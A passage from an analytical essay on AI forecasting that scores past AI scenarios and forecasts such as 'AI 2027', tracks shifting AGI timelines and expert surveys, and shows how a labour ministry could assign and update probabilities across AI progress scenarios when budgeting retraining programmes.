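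The other mistake is to leave out alternative routes. If an outcome can come about in three independent ways, each with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. People tend to underestimate the probability of such outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman contrast them with the success of a plan, which needs every step to work. A plan makes a good story, whereas an outcome with many unlikely causes is hard to picture. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they worded their steps generally enough to cover different technologies. This is a fair answer for the algorithms but less convincing for the second condition, because an AI that took as long as a person to learn a trade could still be very useful if its developer then copied it a million times.

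Removing the second condition raises the result only to 1%. Raising the chance of cheap enough computing to 50% as well brings it to about 3%. A reader who wants an answer in the judges' range therefore has to disagree with several of the figures at once. That may be reasonable if a single belief, such as that AI will soon do most AI research, changes several of them together.

The five conditions about derailment are easier to check. Their probabilities multiply to 38%, so even someone certain that the technology would work could not put the overall probability higher. Before accepting that figure, a reader could set the list aside and estimate directly the chance that none of regulation, caution, war, disease and depression would delay a working technology past 2043. If that estimate is 60%, either the separate estimates are too pessimistic or the reader has overlooked some of the dangers,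 and reviewing the five conditions will help to show which.

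## How well past AI scenarios and forecasts have done

Nobody will know whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders or their contest's judges were closer until AGI arrives or 2043 ends, and a single outcome will be weak evidence about either method. Forecasters build a track record faster by answering many questions that resolve within a year or two. Scenario writers also build a track record as the dates in their stories pass, but assessing it takes more judgement.

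### How to score a probability

The standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the stated probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance and another gives it 30%. If it doesn't arrive, the first scores almost 0 and the second 0.09. If it does, the first scores 0.99 and the second 0.49. The more confident forecaster therefore does 0.09 better if AGI doesn't arrive, but 0.50 worse if it does. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

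Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying either 50% or 90%, where lower scores are better.

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is only one part of accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones gets a better Brier score.

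Checking calibration also takes a lot of questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, five or fewer of them will happen about 15% of the time. In AI the sample is often smaller than it looks, because one breakthrough can raise scores on many benchmarks, and a forecaster who didn't expect it will be wrong about all of them.

### Why a story is harder to mark

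In "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast published in August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote of 2022, "The hype is building." Most readers would mark that as correct, but probably only a collapse in the field would have made it wrong.

A grader also has to decide what counts as one claim. Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up a significant share of the chips made by Nvidia and others. This could count as one prediction or four, and the choice changes the percentage judged correct. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded the essay and also had an OpenAI model extract its predictions. The model found two that the reader had missed, including a remark about 2022 in the section on 2024.

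Some correct predictions were too easy to count for much. In *AI 2027*, a developer in late 2025 trains its model to follow a written list of goals and rules. AI Futures Project concedes in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that this was already true when the story was published. Because the story gives no probabilities for its details, nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

A fair test of a scenario would start before anyone knew the outcomes. Someone other than the author would list its dated claims and what would make each one false. A separate group of forecasters would then give each claim a probability, as a baseline. Once the dates had passed, graders who didn't know where the claims came from would judge whether each had come true. If the forecasters had given ten claims a 30% chance each, about three should come true, so six would be impressive. If they had given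 them 90% each, eight would be slightly disappointing. Nobody seems to have done all of this for any AI scenario.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The 2025 grading comes closest for Kokotajlo's essay. It covers the parts about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

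The post's totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, don't match its rows. A little over half the claims were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Kokotajlo wrote the essay more than a year before ChatGPT came out and never meant it to be right in every detail, so this is a good result.

The grading has obvious weaknesses. One person did it in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5, and every claim marked wrong was rated at least 3. These ratings partly substitute for a baseline, but the grader made them in 2025, when it was hard to remember how odd some of these ideas had sounded in 2021.

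Kokotajlo went through the rest of the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table lists some of the clearest hits and misses.

| What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within about a year | Right |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
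| New factories begin to ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: nearly all were late and the shortage got worse |
| By 2025, developers care less about bigger models than about letting them work longer before answering | Right |
| AI agents come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy | Wrong: developers trained them on maths, coding and web research |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low: more than a billion people use AI |
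| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into separate political camps | Wrong |
| The age of the AI assistant begins in 2026 | Right |

Kokotajlo predicted the technology better than how people would use it. The 2025 grader noticed the same pattern and also thought he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo attributes his success on the technology to repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. If a model can predict text, developers will train it to write text, then to write notes to itself while it works, then to work in teams. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. Political propaganda had no such sequence of steps. Kokotajlo assumed that technology companies would keep taking sides in politics through their moderation decisions, but many stopped.

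Graders can also disagree about the same claim. Kokotajlo's essay predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, but it never defined "substantially". The 2025 grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. Collier described it to him as a mistake because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

A score also doesn't measure how useful the essay was for raising new questions, and a tournament can only score questions that somebody has already thought of. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings because he had reached that point in the story. He predicted that companies would first train them to deny having any, and that this wouldn't last.

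### How *AI 2027* compares with events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put many more numbers into *AI 2027*, and in February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. For each number, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Overall, they estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They found that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

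| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. To their credit, the authors chose a method that makes their own scenario look worse, but 84% could also have been defended.

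The accuracy of the forecast for coding time horizons depends on which of the authors' two predictions is used. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from the authors' April 2025 model. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as in their public graph, which contained an error and was the only one of the two that most readers had seen.

The most important number in the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and in February it was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. They now thought AI was speeding up research about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally believed it was at the beginning.

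Outsiders were at first more generous. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and put reality about one month behind the story. Reality had therefore taken six months to cover five months of the story, a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than a one-month lag suggests. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) credits the authors with foreseeing the uneven success of AI agents. Shopping and browsing agents struggled to find users, while coding agents spread so fast that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said AI was writing practically all of the company's code.

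In August 2026 the authors graded the story again and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the list of predictions. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* they explain that they removed the old ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where reality had been far behind.

They also found a clear miss in the mid-2026 part of the story, where the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes a huge effort to get chips. Nothing like that seems to have happened. American companies had not reached the level of security in the story either. But the authors still think it was about right to put the best Chinese models six months behind and to give China 12% of the world's computing power.

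Their largest numerical error was about how much the public worries about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no change, although they thought AI had become much more prominent, and they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. They may have, but an independent grader would still have scored them on that survey.

Then in November, the *AI 2027* scenario looked too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's study of Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

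This is a single, uncertain measure. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.24. But the rest of the plot depends on this measure. A pace of 65%, 80% or 90% is useful for prediction only if the story has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. Compared with the story, the race between American companies is already closer and China has done less, so later events may differ in more than their dates.

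### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland also publish probabilities, so readers can track their forecasts separately from the story's dates. The table shows the date by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Most of the figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

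| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in the timelines model, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress slower than in the story, and results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and the spread of coding agents |
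| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The last row is approximate. In November the authors each gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The new model in the third row is the AI Futures Model, which the group released at the end of December 2025. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate when such an AI would arrive. With the model's help, Kokotajlo forecast late 2029 and Lifland forecast early 2032.

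News reports in January said the group had postponed its forecast. Several compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected arrival of the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Time horizons had kept doubling quickly, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also made a large cut to the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

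In August the group began relying less on time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would have to manage. Its preferred method now starts from the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. For *u* − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If AI was speeding up programmers by only 20%, it would arrive a year later.

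Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because this method, a similar one based on company revenue and the old one based on time horizons all gave roughly the same date. The group warned that its existing views might have influenced the numbers it picked.

METR's report appeared less than three months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If METR's central estimate is right, *AI 2027* was closer on this point than the model its authors built after deciding the scenario moved too fast.

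Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. One of their estimates uses only the model runs in which AI's contribution had reached a factor of 1.7 by November. The median date for such an AI in those runs is February 2027. But those runs were unlikely under the model, which had just failed for reasons the group had not worked out. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought people should have revised their dates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

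It is reasonable for forecasters to move a date both earlier and later, because if they could tell which way their next revision would go, they ought to make it now. The size of the revisions matters more than their direction. In 2018 Kokotajlo's answers implied a median of about 2070, and in 2021 Lifland's median was 2060. Lifland's has since moved to 2031, then 2035, then roughly 2028. These dates aren't fully comparable, because until August 2026 some of the authors allowed for governments slowing AI down and others assumed that they wouldn't. A labour ministry could reasonably use the group's full range of dates, but it would be unwise to plan around the latest median.

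### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked researchers several times when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer was about 2061 in the 2016 round and about 2060 in the 2022 round. Sarma and colleagues report that it then fell by 13 years, to 2047, in the 2023 round. The median date for the full automation of labour fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, from 2164 to 2116.

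The answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in wording shift the dates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the drop between the two rounds. The drop is probably real, because AI Impacts asked the same questions both times and ChatGPT appeared in between. But a reader comparing two surveys with different wording could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change of opinion.

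Nobody can give these answers a Brier score yet, since the events haven't happened. A drop of 13 years in one year suggests that the 2022 respondents took too little account of what was coming, but it doesn't show that 2047 is right.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments use closer dates, so their errors are easier to see. In August 2021, the same month as Kokotajlo's essay, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted benchmark scores. They expected the best AI system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, they expected about 57% and the best system scored about 68%. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on both, and he moved his median date for AGI from 2060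 to 2050.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored a better 0.25. One question is weak evidence, and these same superforecasters had excellent records on politics and economics. The institute's 2026 panel seems to have made a similar mistake about time horizons.

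Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey run by the website AI Digest. Participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated what the leading AI companies would earn by a wider margin, predicting only about half the actual amount.

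Some published forecasts fall between a forecasting tournament and a narrative scenario. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, for a score of 48%, or 57% with half marks for the partial ones. By the same measures, Kokotajlo's essay scored 54% and 67%, with predictions that reached further ahead. But neither set of predictions included probabilities, and a writer can raise these percentages by making safer predictions.

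### Where the records overlap

SWE-bench Verified scores are one of the few things that both a scenario and a survey predicted for the same year. *AI 2027* was about 10 points too high for mid-2025, and participants in the AI Digest survey were 7 points too high for December. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated one company's revenue, while the survey participants greatly underestimated the combined revenue of several companies. The dates and definitions differ, and many of the participants had probably read *AI 2027*, so this is not a good test of which method is more accurate.

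Elsewhere the two methods covered different questions. In August 2021 Steinhardt's forecasters predicted exact scores on the MATH benchmark, while Kokotajlo predicted that AI systems would write notes to themselves as they worked. Kokotajlo gave no score for MATH, so we can't tell whether he would have predicted it more accurately than the forecasters.

"What 2026 Looks Like" is also famous because its predictions turned out well. Astral Codex Ten called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years, and people graded it largely because of that reputation. If 50 people had each written a scenario in 2021 with a 5% chance of looking this good, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. AI Impacts collected other people's stories that year, but nobody seems to have graded them.

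Fame distorts the record less for forecasts that were well known before their dates arrived. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that AGI was likely by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, four still open and one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade. The scorecard also gives the evidence that would change each verdict, which most gradings leave out.

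*AI 2027* also had a large audience from the start, so its fame doesn't depend on its predictions having come true. Its record so far is therefore better evidence about Kokotajlo's method than the 2021 essay's record is. He told Collier that the essay's success should count for something, but that *AI 2027* covers a shorter period and more changes in technology. The essay took AI from predicting text to working as an agent, while *AI 2027* goes on to large teams of agents, AI that keeps learning after release, new designs and an intelligence explosion. Most of those steps come in the part set in 2027, which nobody can check yet.

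## Giving scenarios probabilities

Forecasters' track records can help a labour ministry decide whose probabilities to trust, but neither the OECD nor the UK Government assigns probabilities to its scenarios. A ministry that can fund only one programme still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario.

### Planning without likelihoods

The UK Government does not give its scenarios probabilities because of deep uncertainty, in which planners don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. It distinguishes this from risk, and says that neither more data nor calculation can resolve deep uncertainty. If so, any probability for the Take-Off scenario would be made up. A low probability could also do harm by leading officials to stop preparing for that scenario.

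The premise fits government behaviour just before superintelligence better than it fits AI capability, where one year of METR's measurements was enough to refute the OECD's scenario of stalled progress for software work. The UK Government also forecasts that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will keep dominating the market for the best models. It gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident it is or score the forecasts afterwards.

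Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, gives similar advice for a different reason. It argues that neither experts nor practised forecasters can reliably predict AI, so planners should test their strategies against several plausible futures. Its evidence includes a 2019 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, where predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts also exchanged millions of words about AI risk over several months without reaching agreement.

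Poor forecasts are a reason to spread probability more widely, but they don't show that planners should stop using probabilities. On yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus predictions had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so they contained some information. Scenario writers also consult many of the same experts, so if those experts can't see far ahead, that counts against the scenarios too.

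Likelihoods can influence which scenarios are chosen even when the scenarios are presented without them. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues began with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. The researchers asked experts for forecasts on each factor, then used software to find the four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that these scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

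Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts. It acknowledges that the ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but a real one will probably work in some and fail in others. Planners setting a budget therefore have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

### One budget, three futures

People who want explicit probabilities argue that spending implies them anyway. A ministry that puts all its money into retraining is acting as if large job losses were likely, and if it never writes that belief down, nobody can check it.

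Suppose the ministry is choosing between doing little, starting a large retraining programme now, and starting a small one that it can expand later. The table gives invented net benefits for each option, in billions of pounds, under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. These scenarios have probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, roughly what a survey of economists found. The last column gives each option's expected value, which is its average benefit weighted by those probabilities.

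| Option | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | −2 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Large programme now | −3 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Small, expandable programme | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

The large programme has the highest expected value, but a ministry that wanted a tolerable result in every scenario would choose the expandable programme, which never loses more than £1 billion.

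The ministry doesn't need exact probabilities to compare these two programmes. If the probability of rapid progress stays at 14%, the large programme has the higher expected value as long as slow progress is less than about 47% likely. Experts therefore only have to judge whether the probability of slow progress is above or below 47%. Even that may be too difficult, since a quarter of the economists put it at 60% or more.

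The example also shows a weakness in the claim that spending implies probabilities. Choosing the expandable programme implies a belief that slow progress is more than 47% likely only if the ministry cares solely about the average outcome. A ministry that dreads losing £3 billion could make the same choice while thinking slow progress unlikely. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept the same forecasts may decide differently because their aims and tolerance for risk differ. A ministry's beliefs therefore can't be inferred from its budget, which is a good reason to ask the ministry to write down its probabilities.

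Looking for a policy with a tolerable result in every future also requires judging how likely those futures are. Suppose someone adds a future in which jobs disappear within months, before the small, expandable programme can grow. Doing little then loses £15 billion, the large programme £4 billion and the expandable one £6 billion. The large programme now has the best worst case, even if the new future has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The choice of policy therefore depends, in effect, on whether someone judges that future plausible enough to include.

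Sarma and colleagues defend planning without agreed probabilities by pointing to defence ministries, which prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This approach works well for contingency plans, which cost little enough that planners can write them for many futures. It is less useful for setting a retraining budget, which cannot cover every plausible disaster.

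### When probabilities have to add up to 100%

A ministry can only divide 100% among its scenarios if they meet two conditions. They must be mutually exclusive, so that no two can both happen, and jointly exhaustive, so that one of them must happen. For three such scenarios:

P(slow) + P(moderate) + P(rapid) = 1

Most published sets of scenarios are not both mutually exclusive and exhaustive. The UK Government states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. They are not exhaustive either, since none describes very capable AI that the economy is slow to adopt. The two endings of *AI 2027* are mutually exclusive but leave out almost every other future.

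Treating each UK scenario as an example of a family of similar futures doesn't solve the problem, because the families overlap and their probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

The UK's three capability trajectories are a better starting point. In the lowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In the middle, it matches most people at most of them, and in the highest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These descriptions still leave gaps, since AI that outperformed experts at 80% of tasks would fall between the middle and highest trajectories.

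To close the gaps, the government could fix a list of tasks, appoint an independent tester and have it answer two questions at the end of 2030:

1. Does the best AI system outperform experts on at least 95% of the tasks? If so, progress has taken off.
2. If not, does it match or beat most people on more than half of them? If so, progress has continued. Otherwise it has slowed.

Every result now belongs in exactly one group. A complete halt would count as "slowed", although no UK scenario describes one.

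Further questions can divide each group. Among the slow futures, the tester could ask whether the best open-weight models are within six months of the best closed ones, which would separate worlds like Open Frontier from those like Slow Burn. If slow progress has a 40% chance, and open models are that close in 30% of slow futures, the two branches have probabilities of 12% and 28%. However many branches a planner adds, they still total 40%, so believable details cannot inflate the total as they did for Tetlock's experts.

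These groups are much broader than the stories. The highest group includes futures in which developers keep extremely capable AI under control, as well as those like Take-Off, in which they lose control of it. An official who gives the highest group a 15% chance must therefore give Take-Off less than 15%.

### What experts expect by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute uses three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots unload dishwashers in some homes.

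In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or even days, and it can write a Pulitzer-quality book and negotiate the contract for it. In all three scenarios, an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI.

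For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked respondents how likely a panel of experts was to judge each scenario the best match for 2030. Under this wording the scenarios cover every outcome, because some scenario is always the closest. The table shows the average probabilities.

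| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The team checked whether each person's probabilities added up to 100% and asked people to correct any that didn't. Answers varied much more within each group than between groups. The AI experts gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.1%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%. Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for experience and region made little difference.

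In February and early March 2026, the 231 experts on the institute's standing panel gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% among the experts in the economic study. The economic study started four months earlier and included a larger share of economists, so it isn't clear how much of the gap reflects a change of opinion. The panel's medians for the three scenarios add up to 94%. Medians need not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do, so a planner who wants weights should use averages or rescale the medians.

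An earlier panel survey shows how easily the wording of a question can make such figures misleading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average answers as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, and later corrected the description. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, and so saw no chance of rapid progress, might still answer 20% for "rapid" because they expected a fifth of the panel to choose it.

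### Forecasts that assume a scenario

A conditional forecast is a probability or estimate that holds if some other event occurs. Karger and colleagues asked people for conditional forecasts of the American economy in each scenario, as well as overall forecasts. For growth from 2025 to 2029, the median economist expected 2.0% a year with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these figures by the probabilities the economists gave the scenarios yields about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast.

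The differences are larger by 2050. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributes about half the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. They are very unsure of this, and their 80% range for annual growth is typically 1% to 7%.

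Conditional forecasts can also show why people disagree. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance but expects 12% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Both forecast 3% growth overall, but they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they disagreed about how likely such AI was. Even if everyone agreed on a probability for rapid progress, most of the economic dispute would remain. A labour ministry might therefore learn more from a study of how firms use capable AI than from another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

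The standing panel has also made conditional forecasts of harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid.

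These gaps do not necessarily measure the effect of faster AI, because a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or more hostile governments. The institute says the comparison only partly isolates the added risk.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions about decisions. They observe that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of a disaster if governments sign a treaty and the chance if they don't.

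Questions about how likely disaster is if governments sign a treaty need careful wording. Governments might sign only once the danger was obvious, so a forecaster could correctly give disaster a higher probability in worlds with a treaty, even if the treaty made everyone safer. The question could ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether governments sign, so that signing is no longer a sign of danger.

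### From scenarios to questions with answers

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. We will learn whether a scenario about 2030 comes true too late to guide a decision now, so planners can work back from each scenario to events that would show fairly soon whether it was becoming more likely. They can then turn these events into questions with clear answers for forecasters. A single question covers very little of a scenario, so Scoblic and Tetlock recommend clusters of questions.

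For the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, one question might be whether unemployment among recent British graduates will exceed a stated level by the end of 2027. Others could ask whether two American companies will receive most of what British firms spend on AI, and whether a government department will let AI decide benefit claims without human review. If forecasters think all three are increasingly likely, officials have a reason to take the scenario more seriously. The forecasts can also be scored in 2027, unlike a forecast of the scenario itself.

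The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two possible futures for 2035. The institute worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about the main milestones and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments. Such prizes encourage people to explain their reasoning, but give them less reason to be accurate than prizes for accuracy would.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, ran a separate project also called AI Pathways. They began with four scenarios for 2030, then had teams of AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters answer questions. On average, only five or six people answered each question. The organisers warned that the results had low to moderate resilience, meaning that another small group could easily have produced different ones.

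Experts disagree about what a given result on tests of AI's ability to do AI research would mean for the world, so METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of how to interpret such tests. Planners can use a result as evidence about a set of scenarios once somebody has estimated how likely the result is in each one.

### Updating three probabilities

Bayes' rule turns those estimates into new probabilities:

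P(scenario given indicator) = P(indicator given scenario) × P(scenario) / P(indicator)

Suppose that in early 2026 a planner starts with the economists' probabilities and chooses one indicator, whether METR will measure an 80% time horizon of at least three hours by the end of May. The planner puts the chance of this at 10% if the world is heading for slow progress, 25% if it is heading for moderate progress and 50% if it is heading for rapid progress. These three estimates are invented. On 8 May, METR reported three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview.

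| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of the indicator | Both together | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 10% | 3.9% | 17% |
| Moderate | 47% | 25% | 11.8% | 52% |
| Rapid | 14% | 50% | 7.0% | 31% |
| Total | 100% | | 22.7% | 100% |

Each entry in the fourth column is the product of the two before it, and the column's total is the overall chance of the indicator. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. Rapid progress becomes more than twice as likely as before, and slow progress less than half as likely.

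The planner can check the estimates by comparing the overall chance of 23% with what forecasters say when asked about the indicator directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question that spring, and the median expert expected the year's longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours. A 23% chance of reaching three hours by the end of May therefore seems reasonable. If the estimates had implied an 80% chance, the planner would have needed to change at least one of them.

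With the new probabilities, the expected value of the ministry's large retraining programme rises from £0.6 billion to £2.4 billion, and the expected value of the expandable programme rises from £0.4 billion to £1 billion. The result depends heavily on the invented estimates. If the chances of the indicator had been 15%, 25% and 35%, the probability of rapid progress would have risen only to 22%.

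The planner also has to lower a scenario's probability when its indicator doesn't appear. If METR had measured less than three hours, the probability of rapid progress would have fallen from 14% to 9%. A planner who would have left it at 14% in that case can't justify raising it to 31% after a measurement of three hours or more. This is why the planner should write down the estimates beforehand.

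The chance of a second indicator in each scenario should be estimated as if the first has already happened. Suppose the same Mythos model also sets a record on a coding benchmark. That is mostly the same evidence, and a planner who multiplied by a similar set of chances would count it twice. Given the first result, the coding record may be nearly certain in all three scenarios, which would make it almost useless for telling them apart. Firms' hiring figures would probably add more.

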